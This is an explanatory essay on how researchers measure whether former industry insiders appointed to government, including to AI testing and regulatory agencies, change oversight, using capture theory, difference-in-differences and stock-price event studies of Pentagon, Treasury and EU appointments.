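# Measuring how industry insiders in government change AI safety oversight

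## Industry insiders in government and what they might change

Governments that oversee an industry often hire people from it. Bank regulators recruit bankers, defense ministries recruit managers from arms manufacturers, and the public bodies that test and investigate artificial intelligence (AI) systems recruit from the companies that build them. Economists and political scientists have studied for decades whether such appointees treat their old industry differently than someone else in the same post would have. Their evidence comes from stock prices, enforcement records, votes, contracts and the text of rules, mostly in finance, defense and telecommunications.

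An industry insider is an official who worked for, advised, sat on the board of or held a stake in a company that the official's agency affects. This includes a founder who still owns shares and an academic who once gave a company a few hours of paid advice. A connected firm is a company with a recorded tie to a particular official, so a company can be connected under one commissioner but not the next. The revolving door is the movement of people between industry and government, in either direction.

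Regulatory capture is harder to pin down, and people use the phrase loosely. Most careful work now starts from the definition in Carpenter and Moss's *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014). New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?* quotes it as a result or process that consistently or repeatedly turns regulation away from the public interest and toward the industry's, "by the intent and action of the industry itself". One lenient ruling is therefore not capture, and neither is poor work by an underfunded agency. In the book's closing chapter, Moss and Carpenter add that capture varies in degree and kind, contrary to the older view that firms simply own agencies.

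An agency full of former industry executives may serve the public well, and an industry may capture an agency where none of its people have ever worked.

### Coming in and going out

An official who hopes for a job at a company has a reason to please or impress it before leaving office, so researchers look for this effect in the last year or two of a public career. An official who has just arrived from a company has old colleagues there, habits of thought, perhaps shares, and a good idea of where the problems are. Researchers have to examine what changes after the official arrives to see the effect of this background.

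Most of the well-known studies are about people leaving oversight jobs. A 2017 survey of the research by Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school, covers patent examiners who went to work for companies whose applications they had handled, credit analysts who joined companies they had rated, and lawyers who left the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US stock market regulator, for private law firms. Simple head counts also tend to track moves from government to business. In a 2025 summary of their work on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, Eckstein, Granov and Shillo report that 495 of 6,430 directors and executives at the large American companies in the S&P 500 index, or 7.7 percent, had come from government. Only 128 of them had stayed in the sector they worked on as officials. Few or none came from the Federal Trade Commission, which matters here because that agency polices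 AI companies. The count is limited to the top ranks of large listed companies and does not include what these people did in office.

Findings about officials who leave for industry do not automatically apply to people who enter government from industry. A patent examiner who approves a future employer's application may be doing so to get the job. A commissioner who spent twenty years at the same company and plans to retire after public service has no such motive, so any leniency must have another cause. The rules also differ. A cooling-off period, which temporarily bars former officials from certain jobs, does not address the ties an official brings into office.

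### The AI agencies and their exposure to capture

An AI agency is any public body that tests AI models, investigates AI developers or writes rules for them. Four agencies recur in discussions of AI oversight, and their legal powers differ widely. CAISI, the US Commerce Department's testing center, cannot compel anyone. Transformer's July 2026 article *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reported that nobody in the federal government or at the leading AI companies has a legal duty to listen to it. The center was founded as the AI Safety Institute, renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025, and known as CAISSI by November 2026. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against any company, including AI developers, that engages in "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, regards this power as broad enough to cover deceptive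 software without new legislation. The EU AI Office is a regulator whose mandate covers the AI market of the whole European Union, according to Araujo, Fort and Guest (2024) in *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*. The UK AI Security Institute tests models and has no direct regulatory powers, although Transformer found that its work feeds into the decisions of other British agencies.

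These differences limit what an insider could change. At CAISI or the UK institute, an insider could influence which models the staff test, how hard they test them and what they publish, but could not reduce fines, because neither body issues them. The organization chart also does not always show who makes a decision. When the US government restricted exports of two Anthropic models in 2026, CAISI had examined the technology, but Transformer attributes the outcome to a contest among White House staff, cabinet members and business leaders. By that account, a study of CAISI's personnel alone would have missed the people who determined the outcome.

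Metcalf (2025), in *AI safety and regulatory capture*, argues that powerful organizations could use safety rules to enrich themselves unjustly, and calls AI safety "a field with enormous potential for such regulatory capture". Dickinson, who relies on Metcalf, names three conditions that raise the risk: rapid innovation, an imbalance of information between industry and regulator, and the concentration of resources in a few companies.

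AI changes quickly, so officials' knowledge goes stale, and the people with fresh knowledge mostly still work for AI companies. According to Dickinson, agencies lack technical specialists, a shortage that recruitment can partly fix. They also lack knowledge of how systems behave in use and how companies weigh one goal against another. Little of this appears in textbooks, so an insider may be the only recruit who knows it. Where a handful of companies employ most of the experts, almost every experienced recruit has ties to a company the agency oversees. Refusing all such people would leave the agency short of staff, but hiring them freely would give it ties to all of these companies.

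Dickinson further argues that legislators should mostly leave AI to general law because AI-specific statutes invite capture. The three conditions alone do not establish that conclusion. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) also warns of capture but recommends the opposite kind of remedy: more technical expertise inside government, independent funding for research, and stricter transparency and ethics requirements.

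In January and February 2024, Wei and colleagues also interviewed 17 sets of experts from government, universities and advocacy groups about whether capture had already happened. Most did not think that US policy on general-purpose AI was captured, though many were uneasy about the industry's influence. The channels they named most often were agenda-setting (15 interviews), advocacy (13) and influence over academic research (10); the revolving door was not among the six most common answers. These opinions predate the appointments and disputes of the following two years, and the interviewers deliberately did not approach anyone then working for a developer of such models. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, a later project from AI Accountability Lab, takes a darker view. Its researchers sorted 100 news articles into 27 patterns of corporate capture and found 249 cases. They drew the articles from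 the periods around the final negotiations on the EU's AI Act and three global AI summits, when lobbying is at its height and reporters are looking for it. The total is therefore much better evidence of press coverage than of how often policy changed.

### Three explanations for what insiders do

If firms do better while their former employees hold office, the reason may be favors, but it may also be the officials' skill or a sincere worldview they acquired while working in industry.

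The favor-trading explanation holds that officials treat a firm leniently in return for past or future rewards. (Academic papers call this "quid pro quo" or "rent seeking".) It builds on Stigler's *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), which treats regulation as a good that politicians supply and industries buy. Its central claim is that an industry usually obtains its own regulation, which then works mainly to the industry's advantage. The industry can obtain four things from the state: subsidies, control over the entry of new rivals, measures against substitute products, and price-fixing. In return, it provides votes and resources, such as campaign contributions and jobs for party workers.

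Stigler had little to say about officials who come from industry. Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that he never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article. He did recognize that employment could serve as payment. He conjectured that many politicians are lawyers because everyone employs lawyers, so a company can reward a legislator by sending work to the legislator's firm, whereas a physician "would have to be given bribes". To get a different regulator, he advised changing its political support and rewarding commissioners on some basis other than their services to the firms they regulate.

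Stigler's list also shows that strict rules can be a favor to an established company if they keep newcomers out, though an insider who writes them will appear tough. Most of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed feared the opposite outcome in AI, rules that are too weak or missing. A researcher has to determine whether a company would want strict rules, or weak or no rules, before deciding what counts as a favor to it.

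Later economists applied the idea to careers. Brezis and Weiss (1997) reason that a firm will try to capture a regulator when the profit from lax regulation exceeds the cost of capture. Open bribes are dangerous, so the firm offers the regulator a job after they leave office, at a higher wage than they could earn elsewhere, and this works as "an implicit bribe". They also note that the regulator's government salary cannot affect decisions, since it arrives whatever the regulator does. The same reasoning applies to wages that a company paid an official years ago, which can influence decisions now only through gratitude. But an official who still holds shares in the company, or hopes to return to it, can gain from decisions that favor it.

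De Chiara and Schwarz (2021) add that a visible revolving door shows officials that the firm is willing to reward leniency, which makes tacit bargains easier to sustain. Even so, a blanket ban is usually worse in their model than a rule that allows or forbids a regulator's move to the firm depending on what the regulator reported about it.

A little notation shows what an official with outside prospects stands to gain. Let W be the extra pay that an industry job would bring, p the chance of getting that job after lenient decisions, and q the chance after strict ones. Let H be the value of any shares the official still holds and g the percentage by which leniency would raise their price. If c is the cost of leniency, in risk to reputation and in conscience, a purely self-interested official goes easy on the firm when

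(p − q) × W + H × g > c.

If a lenient decision would raise share prices by 2 percent, an official with $1 million in shares gains $20,000 from the shares alone. Economists disagree about the sign of the job term, (p − q) × W, where p and q are the official's chances of an industry job after a lenient and a strict decision, and W is the value of that job to the official. If firms hire people who did them favors, p is larger than q, and the hope of a job makes the official more lenient. If firms hire people who proved their ability by bringing hard cases, q is larger, and the hope of a job makes the official stricter.

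That second possibility belongs to the expertise explanation, in which people move because their knowledge is useful on both sides. (Papers also use the terms "human capital" and "regulatory schooling".) Che (1995) argues in *Revolving Doors and the Optimal Tolerance for Agency Collusion* that regulators who want to work in industry later have a reason to learn the industry thoroughly, which also improves their regulation in the meantime. They may also regulate more aggressively to show potential employers how much they know. More surprisingly, Che argues that even the prospect of collusion makes regulators monitor harder, because they must first find something a firm would pay them to keep quiet. Since these deals sometimes fall through, the government learns some of what the extra monitoring uncovers.

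Salant (1995), in *Behind the Revolving Door*, also reaches a favorable result, but it depends on the firm's behavior and has little to do with the regulator's skill. Once a power company has built an expensive plant, a regulator could set prices too low to recover the cost, and a company that expects this will not build. Repeated dealings can support an understanding in which the firm invests and the regulator allows a fair return, but only while each side has something to lose by breaking it. In Salant's model, when managers and regulators serve fixed terms that end together, neither has future dealings to protect, and investment is minimal. Staggered terms and revolving doors can help because a regulator who may later work in the industry still has a stake in the relationship.

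Both models concern officials who may leave for industry. The expertise explanation is simpler for someone arriving from industry, because they already have the skill and the agency gets to use it. Whether they still have the incentive to show off that Che describes depends on whether they plan to return to industry.

In the shared-outlook explanation, insiders sincerely see problems as their old industry does, and no trade is involved. Wei and colleagues discuss this as cultural capture, which works through group identity, networks of relationships and the status that officials attach to people in the industry. They distinguish it from the revolving door, which they class as a way of shaping officials' incentives. Someone who spent years writing a company's safety disclosures may find a rival's vague disclosure normal where a consumer lawyer would find it deceptive.

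Sincere bias and deliberate favors can produce similar evidence, as in two studies described in Chicago Booth's survey. Tabakovic and Wollmann found that patent examiners were more generous to companies near the universities they had attended, and interpreted this as favoritism toward places where the examiners might want to work. Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Israelsen found that credit analysts gave higher ratings to municipal bonds from their home states. Analysts who had moved away were lenient, while those still living there were harsher. Kimberly Cornaggia attributed this to fond memories and thought a deliberate exchange unlikely. An insider who has left a company may also remember it fondly.

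The table sets out what one would expect to see if each explanation were the only force at work.

| Evidence | Favor trading | Expertise | Shared outlook |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connected firm's stock when its insider takes office | Rises; rivals' stocks stay flat or fall | Little change | Rises along with rivals' stocks |
| Penalties after the insider arrives | Fall for the connected firm | Hold steady, or rise for serious violations | Fall across the industry |
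| Case quality after the insider arrives | Strong cases against the connected firm disappear | Fewer weak cases, more that succeed | Sound cases, but some kinds of complaint go missing |
| Penalties just before an official leaves for industry | Fall for the future employer | Rise | No change |
| Case quality just before an official leaves for industry | Falls for the future employer | Improves | No change |

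Real officials have mixed motives, and any single measure can mislead. Fewer penalties might mean that a skilled insider has stopped wasting staff time on trivial breaches. More penalties might not mean tougher enforcement. SEC lawyers who later joined private firms won tougher settlements than their colleagues, which fits the expertise explanation. But Ed deHaan, one of the researchers who found this, acknowledged in Chicago Booth's survey that the lawyers could have picked the easiest cases to win or declined to pursue certain companies. Data on how the SEC chose and assigned cases were not available. Penalties and case quality therefore need to be read together, along with some measure of the cases that an agency never opened.

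### The missing comparison

In 2001 the SEC dropped an inquiry into Deutsche Bank, and a few months later the agency's enforcement director took a job at the bank. Nobody has shown that the two events were connected. To find out, we would need to know how the same inquiry would have gone under a director with no prospect of a job there. Every study of insiders has this problem, because researchers cannot observe what an outsider in the same post would have done. They have to use something else as a comparison, and most disputes in the field are about how well that comparison fits.

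A pattern that looks like industry influence can have another cause, as Stigler's own statistics show. He compared the weight limits that 48 American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. Trucks competed with railroads mainly over short distances, so railroads with short average hauls had more reason to want strict limits. For four-wheel trucks, each additional hundred miles in a state's average rail haul went with a limit about 2,900 pounds higher, allowing for the number of trucks on farms and the quality of the roads. Stigler took this as a sign of industry influence. Carrigan and Coglianese, following Carpenter, suggest that states with long rail hauls may have had sparser populations. Heavy trucks endanger fewer people on empty roads, so a legislature that cared only about safety could have set the same limits.

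Difference-in-differences is the most common remedy. It compares the change in connected firms with the change in unconnected firms over the same period. Take an invented agency and measure its enforcement rate, meaning the number of cases it brings for every 100 recorded violations. In the year before an insider takes office the rate is 20 for connected firms and 18 for unconnected ones. A year later it is 12 and 15. A critic who looked only at the connected firms would blame the insider for a fall of 8. But enforcement fell for everybody, perhaps because the agency lost staff, and the unconnected firms show how much of the fall that accounts for:

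(12 − 20) − (15 − 18) = −8 − (−3) = −5.

The insider's estimated effect is 5 fewer cases per 100 violations at connected firms. Their rate fell from 20 to 12, while the unconnected firms' rate fell by 3. The estimate assumes that under an outsider the connected firms' rate would also have fallen by 3, to 17. Nobody observed that outcome, so the estimate is only as reliable as this assumption.

The assumption fails because presidents and ministers do not appoint people at random, and they often choose an insider because they have already decided to change course. Suppose records from one year earlier show rates of 28 for connected firms and 21 for unconnected firms. The rate for connected firms had then already dropped by 8, and the rate for unconnected firms by 3, before the insider arrived. The difference between those drops is 5, the same as in the original comparison. In this case, the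 government had been easing off the connected firms for a year, the appointment was part of that policy, and the insider may have changed nothing.

Checking earlier years in this way detects policy changes that were already under way, but misses those that begin on the same day as the appointment. Such timing is common after an election, when a new government replaces officials and priorities together. Selection can also work in the other direction. A government about to tighten the rules might appoint an insider to reassure the industry, and the insider would then seem to have caused the stricter rules. Ties to an AI company can also lead to an official's removal. In April 2026 the White House removed a former Anthropic researcher four days after he began to lead CAISI, a move that Transformer linked in part to the administration's hostility toward Anthropic.

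Comparing connected with unconnected firms can miss the effect that the shared-outlook explanation predicts. If an insider goes easier on the whole industry, both groups benefit equally and the estimated difference is zero, even though the insider's influence was at its widest. If the insider instead harasses the old employer's rivals, the unconnected firms do worse and the estimate overstates the favor to the old employer. The comparison is sound only if the insider doesn't affect the unconnected firms, which is hard to arrange in an industry of a few companies that all compete with each other.

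### Diagnosing capture

Even a sound estimate that insiders reduce enforcement against connected firms would not prove capture. Carpenter and Moss set a deliberately high standard of proof, which requires a defensible account of the public interest, a demonstrated shift of policy away from it and toward the industry's interest, and evidence that the industry intentionally acted to bring about that shift. Carpenter observes in *Detecting and Measuring Capture*, his chapter in the same book, that several generations of research have mostly produced correlations between agency decisions and industry interests. According to an article in ProMarket, obstacles to preventing capture include the lack of metrics and the lack of auditors who could apply them without bias.

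People already disagree about what the public interest in AI regulation is. The 17 interviews by Wei and colleagues produced 14 different goals for regulation. Preventing harm came up in 15 interviews, and no other goal, including innovation and competitiveness, came up in more than seven. An insider who relaxes a testing requirement to speed up development moves policy away from preventing harm and arguably toward innovation and competitiveness. A researcher therefore has to specify the goal before looking at the data. Carrigan and Coglianese fault Stigler on this point, because he assumed that private and public interests were in conflict without establishing that they were.

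Evidence of a shift comes from comparisons like the ones above. The definition also requires the shift to be consistent or repeated, and evidence of that takes a series of decisions. An official who stays in office for a few months may not make enough of them.

Evidence of industry action and intent has to come from documents and from the details of the rules themselves. Stigler's truck study includes a good example, which shows the railroads' influence better than his regressions do. Texas and Louisiana limited trucks to a load of 7,000 pounds if they served two or more railroad stations but allowed 14,000 pounds if they served only one. The number of stations a truck serves affects how much it competes with the railroad, but not road wear or safety.

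The shared-outlook explanation fits Carpenter and Moss's definition of capture badly. An official who sincerely agrees with a former employer may change policy substantially without any company asking for it, and their definition doesn't count this as capture unless the industry worked to place the official in government. Wei and colleagues require only that industry influence lead, through an identifiable mechanism, to an outcome against the public interest, and they count shared backgrounds and assumptions among the mechanisms. Two researchers using different definitions could therefore agree on every fact about an insider at an AI agency and still disagree about whether the agency was captured.

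## Stock prices when an insider is appointed

Investors can trade on an insider's appointment without agreeing on what counts as capture. When a president nominates a company's former executive to a department that buys from the company, investors decide within hours whether the news makes the shares worth more, and their trading moves the price. An event study averages these price changes over many announcements to estimate what investors think the news is worth. Share prices react on the day of the announcement, whereas contracts and penalties come months or years after the appointment, when much else has changed. Prices also reflect every way the company might profit, including ways that leave no public record.

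### How an event study works

Share prices move every day for reasons unrelated to appointments, so a researcher first needs to know how a stock normally behaves. The usual tool is the market model, a straight line fitted to the stock's daily returns (its percentage price changes) over a period before the news:

R = a + b·Rm + e.

Here R is the stock's return on a given day and Rm is the return on a broad index such as the S&P 500. The number a is what the stock tends to earn on a day when the market stands still, b is how far it tends to move when the market moves by 1 percent, and e is the remainder that the line leaves unexplained. On the day of the news, the researcher puts the market's actual return into the fitted line and subtracts the result from what the stock really did. The difference is the abnormal return:

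AR = R − (a + b·Rm).

A hypothetical defense contractor has a = 0.02 and b = 1.2. If the market rises 1 percent on the day of a nomination, the stock's expected return is 0.02 + 1.2 × 1 = 1.22 percent. If the stock rises 2 percent, its abnormal return is 2 − 1.22 = 0.78 percent.

The line that predicts a stock's normal return from the market's return has to be fitted to days before the news, because otherwise the reaction to the news would shift the line used to measure it. *The Value of Connections in Turbulent Times* (Acemoglu, Johnson and colleagues, 2013), a study of one Treasury nomination, uses 250 trading days, roughly a year, ending 30 days before the event.

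One abnormal return proves little, because most stocks differ from their predicted return by a percentage point or more on an ordinary day. Averaging over many events lets the effects of unrelated news cancel out. Researchers also add up the abnormal returns of consecutive days to get a cumulative abnormal return. They often report a two-day total because they cannot always tell whether a story broke before or after the market closed. Longer windows capture slow reactions but include more unrelated news.

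### Executives who joined the Pentagon

Luechinger and Moser (2012), in *The Value of the Revolving Door*, applied the method to the US Defense Department, which spends more on contracts than any other department. They covered every post that requires Senate confirmation, from the first President Bush to Obama, which gave them 383 people and 527 appointments. They used company filings and more than 7,000 news stories, press releases and official documents to identify which appointees had been employees, executives, directors or advisers of a listed company in the previous two years, and the day the public learned of each nomination.

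This produced 95 pairings of an appointee with a company. Luechinger and Moser excluded pairings where the company had released other important news on the same day, such as earnings, a dividend, a share buyback or a merger. They also excluded thinly traded stocks and the first trading week after the attacks of September 11, 2001. The remaining 85 pairings covered 58 people and 72 companies.

These companies earned an average abnormal return of 0.82 percent on the day of the announcement and 0.84 percent over two days, so investors reacted immediately and the gain did not reverse the next day. For a company worth $50 billion, 0.82 percent is $410 million. The standard error, which measures how much the average could vary by chance, was 0.27 percentage points, giving a plausible range for the true effect of about 0.3 to 1.35 percent. Leaving out the most extreme 5 percent of reactions at each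 end lowered the average to 0.68 percent, so a few extreme reactions do not account for the result.

The companies might also have been doing unusually well around that time for some unrelated reason. To check, Luechinger and Moser ran the same calculation for days with no appointment. They moved each real date back by 30, 50, 70 and so on up to 150 trading days, which gave 563 placebo events. The average abnormal return on those days was −0.02 percent. This test accounts for any advantage the companies had all along, but not for something that regularly happens on the same day as a nomination, such as a hint from the president about what the department will buy.

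If a tie to a government appointee is worth money, a company's stock should fall when the tie is lost. A few nominees withdrew, lost the Senate vote or died. The Senate rejected John Tower, the first President Bush's choice for Secretary of Defense, by 53 votes to 47, and Colin McMillan died before becoming Secretary of the Navy. Across 13 such events, the connected companies' stocks fell by 0.52 percent on the day and 0.93 percent over two days, but neither fall was statistically significant. With so few cases, the standard error on the one-day figure was 0.68 percentage points, so the data are compatible with anything from a loss of nearly 2 percent to a small gain. The direction of the falls fits the theory, but one can conclude little else from them.

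Share prices could have risen because shareholders welcomed the executive's departure, not the appointment. Luechinger and Moser address this with 19 cases in which the person had left the company earlier, so investors had already reacted to the departure. These companies' shares gained 0.93 percent on the day, about the same as when the appointee still worked there. The gain depended more on the power of the office. Companies tied to appointees in the top two pay grades, which include the secretary, the deputy secretary and the heads of the armed services, gained 1.18 percent, compared with 0.39 percent for companies tied to appointees in lower posts.

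A standard error of 0.27 points across 85 events implies that a single company's abnormal return scatters by about 2.5 points around the average, three times the average effect of 0.82 percent. With that much scatter, a researcher needs around 72 events for 80 percent statistical power, meaning an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of that size if it exists. A single nomination therefore provides almost no evidence, even if the share price moves sharply, and AI agencies have made far too few appointments from listed companies to supply 72 events.

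### One company or the whole industry

The old employer's shares may rise because investors expect the appointee to steer business to that company, or because they expect someone with an industry background to be good for the whole industry. When Gordon England, a former General Dynamics executive, was about to become Deputy Secretary of Defense in 2005, the *Wall Street Journal* called it "good news for the defense industry."

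Researchers separate the two by adding the return on an industry index, Ri, to the market model:

R = a + b·Rm + c·Ri + e.

If investors expect easier treatment for the whole industry, rival companies' shares rise too, and so does the industry index. The line then attributes the old employer's gain to the industry, leaving little or no abnormal return. If investors expect favors for only one company, the index barely moves and the abnormal return remains. In the Pentagon data, including the index reduced the abnormal return only from 0.82 to 0.69 percent. Most of the gain was therefore specific to the connected company, which fits favor trading better than a shared outlook.

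The adjustment's accuracy depends on the index. Luechinger and Moser's indexes divide the economy into ten industries, each much broader than weapons making, so a favor to all weapons makers would still have looked mostly like a favor to one. When Luechinger and Moser (2014) published the study in the *Journal of Public Economics*, they added a more precise test of how close competitors' shares moved on the appointment dates, and found no effect. In a concentrated industry, the adjustment can instead understate a private favor. If the connected company makes up 30 percent of its own index, a 1 percent gain in its shares lifts the index by 0.3 percent, so the adjustment can remove almost a third of the gain even if the favor was entirely private.

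In *The Reverse Revolving Door in the Supervision of European Banks*, Colonnello, Koetter and colleagues (2026) studied people who moved from industry into oversight. They collected the careers of 185 board members at 13 national bank supervisors between 2002 and 2019, almost 40 percent of whom had worked in finance. Across 123 announcements of new board members, the supervised banks' share prices did not react. For the 52 announcements that involved someone with a finance background, the average reaction on the day was −0.01 percent.

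Stock prices rose only for banks with a direct tie to the new supervisor. In 19 of the appointments, the supervisor had once worked for a listed bank in the sample, and those former employers gained 0.49 percent on the day and 0.85 percent over two days. Competing banks in the same country lost value around the same dates. A more competent supervisor would have no obvious reason to help one bank and hurt its competitors, so Colonnello and colleagues lean towards "proximity bias" as the explanation, though they concede that their design cannot fully rule out competence. The gain reached only the weakest conventional level of significance on the first day and had disappeared by the fifth.

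### Correcting for what investors already expected

News of an appointment can leak before the official announcement. In 1989 Dick Cheney, then Secretary of Defense, practically confirmed press rumors about the choice of service secretaries more than a week before it was announced. Once investors have heard the rumor, the stock price already reflects part of the value of the firm's tie to the appointee, so the price change on the day of the announcement measures only the rest.

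Luechinger and Moser split their 85 events by how far the press had anticipated the appointment. The abnormal return was 0.49 percent where the press had named only the eventual nominee. For the other 39 appointments, which were less anticipated, it was 1.20 percent, and 1.40 percent over two days. Without controls, the 0.71-point difference could be due to chance. It grows to 1.14 points and becomes statistically significant when they control for rank, party and board membership, although 85 events is a small sample for a comparison with that many controls.

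Some researchers avoid the problem by studying events that nobody can leak. Mara Faccio first tracked share prices when people moved between companies and government, but reviewers kept pointing out that leaks made this method miss some of the value, her co-author David Parsley told the radio station WPLN. Faccio and Parsley then looked at what happened to the share prices of companies headquartered in a politician's home town when the politician died suddenly. The shares fell by an average of 1.7 percent worldwide and 4 percent in the United States. This method avoids leaks, but a shared home town is a much weaker tie than a former job.

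*Prediction Markets, the True Value of the Revolving Door* (Koch, Luechinger and Moser, 2024) uses prediction markets to measure the anticipation instead of avoiding it. On a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay $1 if a stated event happens and nothing otherwise, so a contract's price can serve as an estimate of the event's probability. In August 2020, for example, a contract on Joe Biden choosing Kamala Harris as running mate cost around 40 cents, according to Washington Monthly. After Biden chose her, it was worth a dollar, and contracts on Susan Rice and Gretchen Whitmer were worth nothing.

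The correction takes one line of algebra. Let V be the percentage by which a tie raises a company's value once the appointment is certain. If investors put the probability at p, the share price already contains a gain of about p × V. When news moves the probability from p0 to p1, the price rises by the difference, AR = (p1 − p0) × V, and therefore

V = AR / (p1 − p0).

Suppose a nomination raises the probability of an appointment from 40 to 100 percent and the stock gains 0.9 percent. The tie is then worth V = 0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5 percent. Investors had priced in the other 0.6 percent while the appointment was still a rumor. The two groups of Pentagon appointments could likewise reflect ties of equal value. If every tie were worth 1.5 percent, gains of 0.49 and 1.20 percent would mean that the announcements raised the probability by about 33 and 80 percentage points.

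Koch and colleagues combined intraday prices from stock and prediction markets for executives and directors who joined the cabinets of Donald Trump's first administration and of Joe Biden. After a nomination, the share price of the nominee's company and the nominee's estimated probability of being chosen both rose strongly, while both fell modestly for the runners-up. An unrelated jump in the stock market would not produce this difference. Although traders had largely foreseen the nominations, the announcements moved the prediction markets significantly, and large upward jumps there coincided with large share price gains.

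This is an improvement, but dividing by a small number magnifies errors. If traders already put the probability at 90 percent, the researcher divides by 0.1, and any unrelated movement in the stock becomes ten times larger in the estimate. The probabilities may also be wrong. Fortune (2026) reported that an anonymous trader on the prediction market Polymarket made roughly $300,000 in the final hours of the Biden administration, one of several cases in which these markets seemed to reveal private information. If someone who knows the president's choice buys contracts the night before and drives the price from 40 to 85 cents, while stock investors notice nothing, the next day's announcement moves the contract by only 15 points but the stock by the full 0.9 percent. The formula then gives V = 6 percent, four times the correct value.

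The Senate may also reject a nominee. If investors think there is a one in ten chance of that, the nomination raises the probability that the person takes office only to 90 percent, and the estimate in the example above becomes 1.8 percent instead of 1.5. The researcher has to check whether a contract pays out on the president's announcement or on confirmation.

### Geithner, Cheney and the value of a crisis

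Timothy Geithner's nomination as Treasury Secretary produced stock gains for connected companies many times larger than those from any Pentagon appointment. Acemoglu and colleagues found that financial companies connected to Geithner gained about 6 percent more than unconnected ones after the first full day of trading, and about 12 percent more after ten trading days.

When he was nominated, Geithner was running the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, a public institution that works closely with Wall Street. He was therefore not an industry insider, and his ties to companies came from acquaintance, not from employment or shares. Acemoglu and colleagues measured these ties in three ways: meetings with a company's executives in Geithner's official diary from January 2007 to January 2009, shared seats on the boards of charities and similar bodies, and whether the company was headquartered in New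 York City. Citigroup had the most diary entries, at 34.

News of Timothy Geithner's nomination as Treasury secretary leaked at about 3 p.m. on Friday, November 21, 2008, and President-elect Obama confirmed it on Monday. On Sunday, the government rescued Citigroup with $20 billion in capital and guarantees on $306 billion of troubled assets. Shares in big New York banks might have risen on Monday whoever was nominated, which makes the effect of the nomination hard to isolate.

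Acemoglu and colleagues tried two ways around this. First, they looked only at the last hour of trading on Friday, before the rescue, when a company with the average number of diary entries, about five, gained roughly 1.6 percent more than unconnected companies. Second, they dropped the 10 percent of companies whose shares had moved most closely with Citigroup's since the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed that September. The average company with diary entries then gained about 3.5 percent over two days, and the average company with a shared board about 8.8 percent. But these two estimates are based on 12 companies with diary entries and 8 with shared boards.

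A second difficulty was that a capable Treasury Secretary would help the weakest banks most, and those might happen to be the banks Geithner knew. Acemoglu and colleagues therefore adjusted for each company's size, profitability, debt, holdings of mortgage securities, and fall in share price during the week of Lehman's collapse. They also left out the 17 institutions that the government later treated as important to the whole financial system. The connected companies still did better in most of these versions of the analysis.

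Acemoglu and colleagues also ran the same regression on 100 trading days when nothing happened to Geithner, and ties to him came out as statistically significant more often than chance would explain. Connected companies' shares tended to move together during the crisis, so the regression overstated statistical significance. They therefore compared each connected company with a weighted mix of unconnected companies whose returns had matched its own over the previous year, and tested the gap against results for 5,000 randomly chosen groups of unconnected companies. By this stricter test, the gain in the first hour was still positive but no longer statistically significant. The later gains came from days when the Citigroup rescue was also moving bank shares.

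In January 2009, unexpected problems with Geithner's taxes put his confirmation in doubt, and the connected companies lost value. Because this happened two months after the Citigroup rescue, there would have to be two coincidences to explain both the November rise and the January fall. The fall was smaller than the rise, however, and less precisely estimated.

Acemoglu and colleagues dismiss corruption as an explanation because Geithner had a reputation for honesty, had never run for office and could have had a lucrative private job at any time. They also doubt that a Wall Street outlook explains the pattern, since this would have favored big banks in general, whereas connected companies did better than unconnected ones of the same size. They settle on what they call "social connections meets the crisis", in which officials who must act fast, with wide discretion and little oversight, rely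 on the people they know. In a summary for VoxEU they add that investors saw no special gain for Goldman Sachs when Henry Paulson, who had run the investment bank, became Treasury Secretary in calmer conditions in 2006. One company on one date is weak evidence because of the low statistical power discussed above, but it is consistent with their explanation.

The best-known null result concerns Dick Cheney, who ran the oil services company Halliburton before becoming Vice President in 2001. In *Estimating the value of connections to Vice-President Cheney*, Fisman, Fisman and colleagues (2012) looked for gains and losses at companies linked to Cheney through their boards when news broke of his heart attacks, and when he was appointed to lead the search for a vice-presidential candidate and then unexpectedly chosen himself. They also tested whether the connected companies' value moved with the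 chances of a Bush victory in 2000 and of war in Iraq. In every case they found the value of a tie "precisely estimated as zero", and they credit American institutions with keeping such favors in check.

The precise estimate of zero for Cheney's ties is much stronger evidence than the estimate for the Pentagon withdrawals, which was too imprecise to rule out a substantial loss. But the two studies measure different things. Many of the companies in the Cheney study were linked to him only through a director who had sat on Halliburton's board while he ran it. Such an indirect tie may be worthless even where a former employer would benefit. An assistant secretary who chooses between two weapons can also do more for a particular contractor than a vice president can, and gets less press attention. Both findings can therefore be right, and the Cheney result would apply to an agency only if its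 insiders had ties as indirect as those and as little direct say over the companies.

### When officials join companies

Companies' stock prices also tend to rise when they hire from government, and these cases show why a price rise alone is not enough to determine its cause. In the Pentagon data, the average abnormal return was 0.79 percent on the day for 85 hires of former officials, though the statistical evidence is weaker. Without the most extreme reactions, the average falls to 0.49 percent, so a few large jumps account for much of it.

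Luechinger and Moser (2020), in *The European Commission and the revolving door*, also studied how share prices reacted when companies appointed former members of the European Commission, the EU's executive. According to *Do companies benefit from recruiting former EU Commissioners?* (2020), published by Moser's university, FAU, they found 51 usable announcements over almost 30 years, and share prices rose by 0.57 percent on the day of the announcement. The gain was larger for Commissioners who had left office within the previous two years, when their contacts and knowledge were fresh. Investors did not react when the same companies appointed board members who had never held high public office, which suggests that they valued the public office itself.

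A rise in share price doesn't show whether investors are paying for influence or for skill. *The Revolving Door for Financial Regulators* (Shive and Forster, 2017) followed American financial companies that hired former staff of the Federal Reserve, the SEC and similar bodies between 2001 and 2015. On the day of the announcement, the companies' shares returned an average of 0.6 percent after adjusting for the industry, and 0.8 percent when the hire became a board member or one of the top three executives. These gains are close to those for the European Commissioners, and someone who had only the share prices might suspect favors in both cases.

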